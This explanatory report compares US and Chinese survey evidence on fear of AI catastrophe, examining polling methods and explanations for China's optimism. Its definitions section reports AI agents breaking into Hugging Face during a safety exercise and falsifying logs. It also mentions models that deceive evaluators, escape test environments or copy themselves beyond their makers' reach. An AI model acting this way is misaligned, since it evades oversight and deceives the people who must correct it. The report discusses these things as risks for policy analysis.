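# Survey evidence on fear of AI catastrophe in the United States and China

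## What it would mean for two countries to fear AI equally

Pollsters and academics in the United States and China ask people what they think of artificial intelligence, including whether it might kill everyone, slip out of human control, or be used as a weapon. The two countries are by most measures the leading AI powers, so the answers bear on whether Washington and Beijing could ever agree to hold the technology back.

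Proposals for such an agreement already exist. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a 2025 opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, called on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to sign a treaty that would restrict AI developers only if their models came close to posing a global threat. Such a treaty could use a halt trigger, an AI capability whose appearance would oblige both countries to stop training more powerful systems. One possible trigger is the ability to help an amateur make a bioweapon. Other proposals set limits based on computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed strict oversight of any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computing power, with a network of safety institutes that could pause a project if its risks were unacceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature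 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposed that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of training outright. A cap on computing power spares negotiators some of the argument over which capability to fear, whereas a halt trigger requires both countries to fear the same one, or at least act as if they did.

There are signs that officials and executives in the two countries fear AI equally. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a guidance document, identifies risks from models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* compares these with the worries of American AI executives. Wong (2026) argued in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* that the two governments share an interest in preventing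 catastrophe and should jointly draw up indicators of how dangerous a given model is, but he cited no survey.

Surveys can support either side of this argument. People who doubt that the two countries fear AI equally can cite polls on optimism, such as the Edelman survey reported in Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025), in which 54% of Chinese respondents and 17% of American ones embraced greater use of AI. The other side can reply that a person may both like and dread a technology, so pollsters have to ask about dread to measure it.

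Public fear may not decide what the two governments do about AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His account, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention polls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that whether each country gets better at AI safety matters far more than whether they agree to do the same things. Still, both countries would have to give something up in a halt, and a government would presumably struggle to maintain one if its people saw no danger.

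### The dangers people have in mind

*Extinction risk* is the chance that AI kills all humans or, in some surveys, that it permanently disempowers them. For example, an AI system could design a virus nobody could survive and get it released. Wong counts as existential any risk that could permanently thwart humanity's long-term potential, which would include a world where people survive but have no say. A respondent may think that outcome likely but literal extinction absurd, so the wording of each survey matters.

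*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, a program might copy itself to computers its makers can't reach and carry on with its task. In a milder event that has already happened, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

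*Misuse* is deliberate harm that people do with AI, for instance a terrorist group that gets a chatbot to help it make a bioweapon.

*AI weapons* are weapons and military systems in which AI helps choose or attack targets. The clearest example is a drone that picks out a person and fires without a soldier's approval.

These categories overlap. Extinction is an outcome, while loss of control and misuse are possible causes of it, though most misuse would fall far short of extinction. A swarm of armed drones belongs under misuse if an army uses it against civilians, and under loss of control if it fails to respond to a recall order. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whom VOA interviewed, divides AI incidents into accidents and deliberate attacks, and an AI weapon could be involved in either.

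The public seems to distinguish between harm caused by AI itself and harm caused by people using it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans said they were concerned about a threat to human survival, but the university's Brian O'Neill remarked that they were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. If one country mostly fears people misusing AI and the other mostly fears AI itself, a single question about "AI risk" could produce the same percentage in both.

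### Four meanings of "equally feared"

Suppose the pollster asks everyone in two countries perfect questions about one danger, extinction from AI. "Equally feared" could still mean that the same share of people worry, that they worry with the same intensity, that they rank AI the same among the dangers they face, or that they would give up as much to avoid extinction. The figures below are invented.

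| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Worried at all that AI could kill everyone | 60% | 60% |
| Very worried | 30% | 10% |
| Rank of AI among ten dangers | 7th | 2nd |
| Would accept a lower income in return for a halt | 25% | 45% |

Someone who saw only the top row would conclude that the two countries fear AI equally, but A is more frightened on the second row and B is on the third. These results can all be true at once. For example, people in A may worry strongly about AI but rank it seventh, behind problems such as war, crime, prices and the climate, while people in B have few worries and AI is one of them. The bottom row depends on how much people would lose from a halt as well as how much they fear AI. If hardly anyone in B earns a living from AI, people there would lose little from a halt, and mild worry is enough for many of them to support it.

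The choice makes a large difference in real polls. In September 2026 the firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. These add up to 63%, the figure used in headlines. Without the "moderate" group, the total is 37%. Another country could also reach 63% with hardly anyone in the "almost certainly" group.

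In the same poll, 48% wanted a pause in AI development and 31% wanted development to continue. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, which is a different question because it mentions a drawback of slowing down.

For a halt trigger, the bottom row of the table is probably the one that matters, because a halt means giving something up. Unfortunately, it is also the row where respondents can most easily overstate their willingness, since telling a survey they would accept a lower income doesn't reduce what they earn.

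### What pollsters ask

A *benefit question* is about whether AI is good, exciting or more helpful than harmful. Edelman's item on embracing greater AI use is an example. It doesn't mention catastrophe, so someone who expects AI to cure diseases but also thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of ending the world could still answer yes.

A *threat question*, such as Quinnipiac's on human survival, is about whether a named AI danger is likely, serious or worrying. It measures the fear directly, but it also mentions the danger to people who may never have thought about it, and some of them will say they are concerned because concern sounds sensible.

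A *probability estimate* replaces the adjective with a number. GovAI's *Appendix B*, the questionnaire of a 2019 American survey, has a good example. Each respondent saw five dangers, drawn at random from a list of 15, and rated how likely each one was to happen within ten years on a scale of seven bands from "less than 5%" to "more than 95%". The researchers then gave each band a single value, usually its midpoint. Averaging the answers with those values, and leaving out the people who didn't know, gives about 44% for the "harmful consequences" of AI, level with synthetic biology at the bottom of the list, and about 69% for large cyber attacks.

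That scale is poorly suited to measuring estimates of extinction risk. Its lowest band runs from zero to 5%, so someone who puts the chance at one in a million gives the same answer as someone who puts it at one in 25, and much of the serious disagreement about extinction falls within that band. The item also covered "intended or unintended consequences" together, which merges misuse with accidents.

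A *ranking* compares AI with something else. GovAI's averages can be used to make one, although no respondent ranked anything. A ranking only compares the items on its list. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten Americans thought it highly important for their government to keep AI under human control, and about half thought the same of promoting innovation. These results rank control above innovation as an aim of AI policy, but they don't show whether Americans fear AI more than war or inflation.

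A *policy question* is about what a government should do, and the result depends on the options offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which a yes-or-no question about a halt could not have shown. The result also depends on what people see before they answer. GovAI showed people five everyday uses of AI, such as blocking spam or diagnosing skin cancer, just before asking whether they supported its development, and 41% supported it while 22% opposed it. Those numbers might have been different if the survey had opened with bioweapons instead.

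### Who answers, and whether they answer the same question

In a random sample, every adult has a known chance of being selected, so a statistician can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the true figure. For an online quota panel, a company signs up internet users who are willing to take surveys, then fills places until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and income. The sample may still differ from the population on other traits, such as a liking for technology, which is an obvious concern when the survey is about AI.

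Polls that people opt into may come without a margin of error, as PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls* warns, because nobody knows how likely a given person was to end up in the sample. They also tend to be less accurate. In 2023 Pew Research Center compared six online surveys of American adults, and the three from opt-in sources had about twice the average error of the three from randomly recruited panels. If a pollster uses a random sample in one country and an opt-in quota panel in the other, the difference in methods may account for some of the gap between the countries.

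The remaining condition is *measurement equivalence*, which means that people in both countries understand the question and use its answer scale in the same way. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) points out that the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. A question about super intelligence may make people think of different machines than a question about artificial intelligence would, and translation into Chinese could change the meaning further. If people in one country avoid the ends of any scale, fewer of them will tick "very worried" however frightened they are.

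Researchers can test for some of this when a survey contains several questions about the same fear. A weak form of equivalence requires only that the answers be related to each other in the same pattern in both countries. To compare averages, researchers need a stronger form, in which two people with the same underlying fear give the same answers on average whichever country they live in. Researchers can't test for either form when a survey has only one question on extinction, because they have no other questions to compare it with.

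### The arithmetic of a comparison

Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, describe the margin of error as the range within which the true answer likely falls. By convention "likely" means 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who give a certain answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half. With 1,000 respondents it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points.

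Now take 1,000 people in each country. Either result may be off by 3.1 points, but the two errors are independent and will sometimes cancel, so the margins don't simply add up. One squares them, adds the squares and takes the root: √(3.1² + 3.1²) is about 4.4. (The rule of thumb in Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, that the margin on a lead is about twice the ordinary one, is for two candidates in a single poll, where one candidate's gain tends to be the other's loss.)

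Suppose 52% of Americans and 49% of Chinese respondents call extinction a real possibility. The gap is 3 points, with a margin of error of 4.4, so the true share could be anywhere from 7.4 points higher in the United States to 1.4 points higher in China. That range is too wide to conclude either that Americans worry more or that the two countries worry equally. Anyone claiming equality must first decide how small a gap counts as none. If the answer is two points, the survey needs about 4,800 respondents in each country.

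The 4.4-point margin is optimistic. Pollsters weight their data, counting some respondents more heavily to make up for groups that are hard to reach, and this widens the margin. According to Brewminate's *Key things to know about election polls in the United States*, the real margin is often about double the reported one, which would make it nearly nine points here.

The formula also accounts only for random sampling error. It leaves out errors from bad translation, from people the sample could never have reached, and from respondents who hide their views. For example, suppose exactly half of each country is worried and the American poll measures this correctly. In China, a slightly harsher word for "worried" lowers the result by 6 points, and an online panel that overrepresents worried people raises it by 4. Another 5 points are lost to preference falsification, in which respondents hide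 their worry because it seems unwelcome. (A list experiment, where nobody has to state the view outright, can reveal some of this.) The Chinese figure is then 43%, which leaves a gap of 7 points between two equally worried countries, well outside the margin of 4.4. Interviewing 10,000 people in each country would shrink the margin to 1.4 points but would not reduce the false gap.

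## The case that the Chinese public fears AI less

The gaps between China and the United States in published polls are much larger than the 7 points that survey errors produced in the invented example above. In 2022 the polling company Ipsos found that 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and the gap has not narrowed since. People who believe the Chinese public fears AI less can cite polls like this one and argue that someone who expects AI to do much more good than harm probably doesn't expect it to kill everyone.

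### Four years of polls

The Ipsos AI Monitor, a survey of about 30 countries, asks every year whether people agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Malay Mail (2026) reports that 85% of Chinese respondents and 38% of Americans agreed in the 2026 edition, a gap of 47 points. The gap was already 43 points in the 2022 edition, which came before the release of ChatGPT. It therefore opened before most people had used a chatbot, and years of chatbot use have not closed it.

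The global average in 2026 was 55%. China was 30 points above it and the United States was 17 points below, so roughly two thirds of the gap between the two countries is unusual Chinese optimism and the rest is unusual American pessimism. A full explanation therefore needs to cover both countries.

Some newspapers credit figures like these to Stanford University's AI Index, though the figures they give sometimes differ. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), the index's chapter on attitudes, bases its country rankings of optimism on Ipsos data, not a separate poll. This edition uses a survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Chinese agreement with the benefits statement rose by 9 points between 2022 and 2025, which would put it at about 87%. Ipsos gave Stanford the Chinese data for 2025 separately and may not have published them, so outsiders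 can't easily check that number. Agreement also rose outside China, and an earlier edition of *Public Opinion* found increases in 18 of the 26 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2022 and 2024.

In the largest academic survey, Chinese respondents were also more positive about AI than Americans. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with just over 1,000 in each country. The University of Melbourne ran the study, and the accounting firm KPMG helped fund it. Different translators put the questions into each language and back into English to catch changes of meaning. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports that 69% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. According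 to a summary of the Chinese results from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The remaining respondents, about a fifth, presumably thought the two were balanced or didn't know.

The same study contains another 69%, the share of Chinese respondents who considered current AI safeguards adequate. The American figure on safeguards is 29%, so the newspaper's 69% and 35% must come from a different question. In September 2026, *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cited "a recent survey" in which 69% of Chinese people saw more benefits than risks, but didn't name the survey. The number and wording match the Melbourne result, so it is probably the same survey. If so, the answers were about twenty months old when Xinhua cited them, and its figure adds no new evidence.

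*Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (Wei, 2026) cites a finding by the public relations firm Edelman that 87% of people in China and 32% in the United States trust AI. In September 2026, the bank Morgan Stanley asked about AI use. The Slovenian news site 24ur, citing a CNN report, gives the results of that survey and of a second Ipsos question from 2026, on whether AI products make people excited. The table shows these results and those of an earlier Edelman question on whether people embrace greater use of AI.

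| Survey | Question | China | US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2022 | More benefits than drawbacks | 78% | 35% | 43 |
| Melbourne/KPMG, 2024–25 | Benefits outweigh risks | 69% | 35% | 34 |
| Melbourne/KPMG, 2024–25 | Current safeguards are adequate | 69% | 29% | 40 |
| Edelman, reported 2025 | Embrace greater use of AI | 54% | 17% | 37 |
| Edelman, reported 2026 | Trust AI | 87% | 32% | 55 |
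| Ipsos, 2026 | More benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 38% | 47 |
| Ipsos, 2026 | AI products make me excited | 83% | 33% | 50 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2026 | Use AI at least weekly | 80% | 54% | 26 |

Four organisations got these results with different questionnaires, and Chinese respondents are more positive about AI in every row. Sampling error can't account for that. Even if weighting doubles the margin of error on the Melbourne study's 34-point gap, that margin is only about 8 points. Age and schooling don't explain the pattern either, since Stanford HAI notes that the Melbourne study's differences between countries hold after controlling for both.

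Nor is it enough to point out that online panels miss many rural and older Chinese people. Suppose that everyone the Ipsos panel fails to represent would reject the benefits statement. The panel would still only have to represent 45% of Chinese adults for the national figure to match the American 38%, since 45% of 85% is about 38%. (This takes the answers themselves at face value.)

Gallup also published a poll of 37 countries in September 2026. Positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of them, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). This count doesn't show whether Chinese adults are more positive than American ones, or even whether China was polled. It does suggest that positive feelings about AI are the norm worldwide.

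### Trust that the government will step in

The explanation with the most survey evidence is that Chinese people expect their government to deal with AI's dangers. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the technology research firm Omdia, said in a CNN report relayed by 24ur that people in China strongly believe the government will intervene if anything goes badly wrong, while Americans tend to think weak oversight lets big corporations escape responsibility. A 22-year-old business student in Beijing said in the same report that the government was fully capable of managing AI's risks.

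24ur supports this with another Edelman result, in which 86% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans trusted their government to do the right thing. But that question isn't about AI, and a person could trust the government on roads and schools while doubting that it understands chatbots.

The Melbourne study comes closer, because it asked how much confidence people had in various institutions to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. At least 65% of Chinese respondents had moderate or high confidence in their government, while at least half of Americans had little confidence in theirs. The table's figures on safeguards, 69% and 29%, average the answers to four statements, including one that there are enough safeguards to make the respondent feel comfortable. Across the whole sample, people who thought the safeguards adequate also tended to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67,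 where 1 is a perfect match). In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model, these views about rules and institutions predicted trust in AI more strongly than knowledge of AI, its expected benefits or worry about its risks.

There are two problems with reading this as cause and effect. First, people who already like AI may assume the rules are good enough, which would produce the same correlation. Gillespie and colleagues warn that their models don't establish causes. Second, Chinese respondents trust nearly everyone involved. More than 90% had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, compared with somewhere between 46% and 60% of Americans. If the Chinese were calm only because they expected the state to restrain the companies, they would probably have less confidence in the companies.

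Knowledge of the rules can't fully explain Chinese trust in AI safeguards either. In the Melbourne study, 49% of Chinese respondents knew of a law or policy on AI in their country, compared with fewer than 17% of Americans. But 69% of Chinese respondents think the safeguards are adequate, so at least a fifth think so without knowing of any. Some of this trust seems to come from trust in the government in general.

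Survey results from other countries give the explanation some support. Ipsos asks people whether they trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. In Stanford HAI's chart of the 2025 answers, the United States ranks last, at 31%, and Singapore, one of the countries most optimistic about AI, ranks first, at 81%. The chart doesn't include China, so the most important comparison isn't available. The wording of the question also matters. When Pew Research Center asked in the same year about regulating AI "effectively", 44% of Americans trusted their government to do it.

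If Chinese optimism about AI comes mainly from trust in government, polls measuring that optimism are more relevant to fear of catastrophe than they first appear. People who expect officials to shut down a dangerous system in time have a reason to fear losing control of AI less, whatever they think of the technology. The New York Times interviewed Chinese parents who let their children use AI toys because they believe the government wouldn't allow a model to produce anything harmful. But Xi Jinping has told a meeting of party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control", and if officials repeated that warning often enough, a public that trusts them could presumably become worried quite quickly.

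### Rising living standards and national pride

Another explanation is that technology has improved life in China within living memory. The New York Times quotes Afra Wang, a technology writer, on her grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock so that her children would get to school on time. Her grandmother now shops on her phone while delivery drones fly over her flat. Wang writes that to someone with that experience, AI looks like the next step in a process that has only gone forward. Grace Shao, a technology analyst interviewed by CNN, makes a similar point about electric cars, batteries and supercomputers. Xinhua also includes a society used to rapid change in its list of reasons.

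None of them cites a survey that tests the idea, but the Melbourne study offers some indirect evidence. In emerging economies, where living standards have mostly risen fast, 57% of people trusted AI and 84% accepted its use. In advanced economies the figures were 39% and 65%. People in India and Nigeria rated their countries' safeguards slightly higher than people in China did. So much of the gap between China and the United States may be a general one between poorer, growing countries and rich ones, not something specific to China. Singapore is a counterexample, because it is rich and its people are optimistic about AI.

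Wei, a former correspondent for the state broadcaster China Central Television, thinks the main factor is young people's job expectations. In the United States, he notes, 59% of people aged 18 to 29 told the Harvard Youth Poll that AI threatened their job prospects, and 48% of the youngest workers told Gallup that AI's risks at work outweighed its benefits, up 11 points in a year. In a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people, the share worried about AI taking jobs fell from 60.5% to 39.4%. These questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but Ipsos asked the same question in each country, and Chinese respondents were among the most hopeful about AI's effect on jobs. In the United States, 33% thought AI would make their job better, compared with 40% worldwide.

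This may explain much of the optimism gap, but it also makes optimism weaker evidence about fear of catastrophe. If Americans dislike AI because they expect it to take their jobs, their low scores on benefit questions are not evidence that they expect extinction.

National pride is also a popular explanation. When the Chinese company ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a program that generates realistic video, American film workers said it would make their jobs obsolete. The New York Times reports that in China, a hashtag about foreigners praising Seedance trended on social media, and the director Jia Zhangke used the program to make a short film in which he discusses moviemaking with an AI version of himself. Su told CNN that the Chinese have always seen technology as a source of pride.

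Pride in the national AI industry probably contributes something to Chinese optimism, but it doesn't explain the pattern across countries. American companies build many of the most capable models, so pride ought to make Americans optimistic too, and it hasn't. Nigerians are about as satisfied with AI safeguards as the Chinese, though Nigeria has no famous AI industry.

### Everyday use

Chinese people also encounter AI more often in useful forms. The New York Times describes driverless taxis in more than a dozen cities, hotel delivery robots, medical chatbots that save patients from queuing, and assistants inside the apps people already use for maps and shopping. Most leading Chinese models are free, and companies have given away cash and luxury cars to get people to download them. A government plan calls for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Bai Guo, who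 studies the digital economy at a business school in Shanghai, told the newspaper that people find AI useful and interesting, while dangers such as unemployment still feel remote.

The survey evidence fits this account. In Ipsos's 2025 data, 78% of Chinese respondents believed AI would help them get things done faster, compared with 56% worldwide. In the Melbourne study, 82% of Chinese respondents had experienced or seen benefits from AI. More than 80% of Chinese employees said they used it regularly at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe.

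Estimates of the difference in AI use vary by survey. Morgan Stanley found that 80% of people in China and 54% in the United States use AI weekly. But in the Chinese survey that Wei cites, only about 54% used AI at all, while Stanford HAI reports a Pew survey in which more than 60% of American adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. Those two surveys would put Americans ahead. They aren't directly comparable, because Pew's question covers any interaction people notice, not just deliberate use, and the Chinese survey may predate some of the growth in use. Still, Morgan Stanley's 26-point gap is less certain than the gaps in attitude.

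It is also unclear whether using AI makes people like it. Gillespie and colleagues compared their results with those of a survey they ran in 17 countries, including China and the United States, in late 2022. Between the two surveys, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%. Meanwhile, people in most of those countries became less willing to rely on AI, and more of them were worried about it. Reported workplace use grew most in Australia, Canada, the United States and Britain, all countries where trust in AI is comparatively low. In Brazil, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%.

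So if everyday use explains Chinese optimism, it must be because of the kind of use. A free medical chatbot that saves an afternoon in a waiting room might make a better impression than a writing assistant required by an employer. Alternatively, people who are already enthusiastic about AI may use it more. Following the same people over several years could separate these explanations, but the Melbourne team interviewed different people each time.

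### A debate with few voices of alarm

In the United States, executives and researchers at the leading AI companies publicly call for slower development because of the threat to humanity, and the news often covers their warnings. People in China hear fewer such warnings from such prominent people. The New York Times suggests that officials who promote AI as an engine of growth may also be silencing pessimists. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. China also has no independent trade unions, which in the West have been among the loudest critics of AI.

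This explanation covers both halves of the gap, since it would make Americans more pessimistic than average and the Chinese more optimistic. It also concerns catastrophe directly. Films aside, few people would come up on their own with the idea of a machine that deceives its makers and escapes, so hearing it from a well-known scientist could make a large difference.

This evidence shows what people can read and hear, but not how it affects their views. The New York Times cites no poll testing whether Chinese respondents who have come across more warnings about AI are less optimistic. Under censorship, people could really fear extinction less, for now, because they have never heard the arguments for the risk, or they could have heard them and be keeping quiet, in which case the polls overstate the difference between the two countries. Some concerns about AI are still public. The same article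 reports that a well-known game developer has warned about intellectual property, that a feminist group has complained about sexual deepfakes, and that the government has promised a plan for AI's effects on employment.

### From liking AI to not fearing it

The evidence so far concerns whether people like AI, but we can reasonably infer something about fear from it. One reason is what psychologists call the affect heuristic. People who feel good about a technology tend to judge its dangers to be small, even when their feelings have little to do with the dangers. If that holds here, a country that is 50 points more excited about AI should also see less danger in it.

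The best single figure for this argument is the 10% of Chinese respondents in the Melbourne study who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Asking people to weigh benefits against risks, unlike asking whether they are excited, should make their answers reflect any dread they feel. Someone who seriously believed AI had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone would find it hard to say its benefits were greater. Taken literally, the 10% would then be close to a ceiling on the share of Chinese people who hold that belief.

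But respondents were probably not thinking about extinction. The Melbourne team randomly assigned each person one of four subjects for its questions about AI in society: generative AI such as chatbots, a system that helps doctors diagnose disease, a system that helps managers hire staff, or AI in general. A person thinking about cancer scans can sensibly say that the safeguards are adequate and still believe that some future system will escape human control. Ipsos's phrase "products and services using artificial intelligence" similarly suggests apps and gadgets already on sale.

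The same survey also shows that people in China can approve of AI and still worry about it. Of the Chinese respondents, 67% were concerned about negative outcomes from AI. Only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, so at least 57% were concerned but didn't hold that view.

The polls therefore establish that people in China think much better of AI, as they currently know it, than Americans do, and that this difference has lasted. That makes it more likely that they also fear catastrophe less, but the polls don't measure how much less, because most of the questions in the table are about benefits, the rest are about trust and use, and none are about threats.

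## The case that the two publics' fears are closer than optimism polls suggest

People who think the two publics are about equally afraid can accept the optimism figures and argue that a question about AI's benefits doesn't measure fear. They can also point to Chinese scientists who warn of catastrophe and to growing unease among ordinary workers.

### Liking AI and fearing it at once

Suppose 80% of a country's people call AI beneficial and 45% fear it will cause a catastrophe. Even if all of the 20% who don't call AI beneficial fear a catastrophe, the remaining 25% who fear one must call AI beneficial, so at least a quarter of the country holds both views. In general, the smallest possible overlap is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, or zero if the sum is below 100.

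Ipsos found that 85% of people in China and 38% in the United States see more benefits than drawbacks in AI. If 45% of people in each country feared catastrophe, at least 30% of people in China would have to hold both views, while in the United States possibly nobody would. The two publics would then be equally afraid despite a 47-point gap on benefits. This only shows that equal fear is possible, because the same benefit figures would also fit a China where 5% fear catastrophe and a United States where 60% do.

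It can also be reasonable to hold both views. Take a woman who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and a 95% chance that it brings better medicine and shorter working hours. If she answers a benefit question with the likeliest outcome in mind, she will say that AI does more good than harm. If she weighs each outcome by its probability, her answer depends on how bad she thinks extinction would be. Call the value of the good outcome B and the loss from extinction L. AI comes out ahead if

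0.95 × B > 0.05 × L

which means that L must be less than 19 times B. Someone who thinks mainly about her own family's next few decades might accept that. Someone who counts all the generations who would never be born probably wouldn't.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% can think AI's expected benefits outweigh its risks only if she considers extinction less than 4 times as bad as AI's benefits would be good. That is much harder to accept than the limit of 19 times at a 5% chance. So the share of Chinese respondents who think extinction fairly likely may not be much higher than the 10% in the Melbourne study who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but the share who would give it a 5% chance could be. Even a 5% chance is alarming, since few people would board a plane that had a one-in-20 chance of crashing.

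### Surveys that ask about worry

Some surveys let people report both good and bad feelings about AI. Gallup did this in its 2026 poll of 37 countries, including China. Cave reports in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* that, on average across the countries, 72% of people felt curious, happy or excited about AI and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. These figures add up to 113%, so on average at least 13% of people had both kinds of feelings.

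Surveys can also detect mixed feelings by offering a middle answer. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. If Pew had offered only two answers, most of that last group would have had to pick a side, and the excited share would probably have been well above 9%. Some of the 85% in China might likewise choose a middle answer if Ipsos offered one. Wording can explain only so much, though. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys with different questions and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

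Ipsos's question on nervousness is a fairer test of whether the two publics are about equally afraid. Ipsos asks separately whether AI products make people nervous and whether they make them excited, and a person can say yes to both. In 2026, 83% of Chinese respondents were excited, so if more than 17% were nervous, some must have been both. But the pattern across countries is evidence against near-equality. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* places the United States with Canada, Australia and Britain in a group of English-speaking countries that are more nervous and less excited about AI. This grouping doesn't show how many points separate Americans from the Chinese, so it can't settle whether their levels of fear are nearly equal.

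Gallup's results support the same conclusion. According to Cave, the seven Western high-income countries in the poll dominated its ranking of the most concerned, and the United States came first, so China must rank lower. Among Americans, 68% of daily AI users were worried, as were 80% of less frequent users and 74% of those who had never used it. Respondents may not all have had the same thing in mind. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, warn that a question people understand easily in one country may confuse people in another, because awareness and use of AI differ so much. Across the 37 countries, the median share of people who had never tried AI was 57%.

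*Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), by the consultancy GlobeScan, compares the shares of Generation Z, roughly people born between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, who called the dangers of AI "very serious" in 2025. The United States and India tied for the highest share among 33 countries, at 40%, and young Chinese people were far less likely to give that answer. This is evidence that the two publics are not equally afraid, although it covers only one generation and doesn't show which dangers respondents had in mind. It also counts only the strongest answer, so a reluctance to use the ends of a scale could lower the Chinese figure.

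However, the same results support the argument that liking AI and fearing it are separate, because a country's optimism is a poor guide to how seriously its young people take the dangers. Indians rate their country's AI safeguards slightly higher than the Chinese do, yet young Indians are as likely as young Americans to call AI's dangers very serious. In Singapore, one of the countries most optimistic about AI, 30% of young people called the dangers very serious, the same share as in Britain.

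### The "last bus"

A 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk offers a reason why Chinese enthusiasm might hide anxiety. In the 1990s the Chinese government exposed state-owned companies to market competition, and by the end of 1999 more than 24 million workers in the state sector had lost their jobs. People called this *xiagang*, "stepping down from the post". Many workers also lost the housing, medical care, pensions and childcare that their work unit had provided. The north-east suffered most. In one industrial district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs.

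Meanwhile, the Pearl River Delta in the south was booming. People saw some neighbours grow rich while others sank into poverty, and often concluded that the losers had been lazy or slow. The state described the changes as inevitable and told people to seize new opportunities. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will be left behind for good. Around 2000 that opportunity was learning English, and in the late 2010s it was learning to code. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses in AI. In 2026, thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, despite government warnings about its security risks.

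If people believe that nobody can stop a frightening change, their best response is to adapt to it early. A frightened person may then behave like an enthusiast, using AI and telling a pollster that it is beneficial. But he would mean that he can't risk being without it, while the enthusiast would mean that it improves life.

The essay argues that the usual poll questions, which ask whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks or whether people trust or accept it, can't distinguish between these two people. The questions also can't separate what is good for the country from what is good for the respondent. The economist Nie Huihua has compared the reforms of 1998 to major surgery without which the patient would have died. Someone who sees AI the same way could call it beneficial while expecting it to hurt them. According to Asterisk, 95% of Chinese respondents are willing to accept AI and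 49% believe it will replace jobs. If those figures describe the same population, at least 44% hold both views.

The criticism of the questions is fair, because none of them asks people why they like AI. The historical explanation is less certain, since it rests on interviews, fieldwork and examples rather than a survey measuring the fear of being left behind. Pollsters could test it. If memories of the layoffs matter, AI users in the north-east should be more anxious than those in the Pearl River Delta, with the greatest difference among people old enough to remember the 1990s. The essay accepts that some of the enthusiasm is real.

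A more basic problem with using the essay as evidence of equal fear is that it describes a fear of being without AI. Someone with this fear will want AI sooner, and the fear gives them no reason to expect that the technology will escape human control.

### What leaders in both countries have said

Evidence about catastrophe itself comes from scientists and officials. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compiled public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries, focusing on artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They found leaders in both countries who were concerned about such systems, about AI escaping human control, and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

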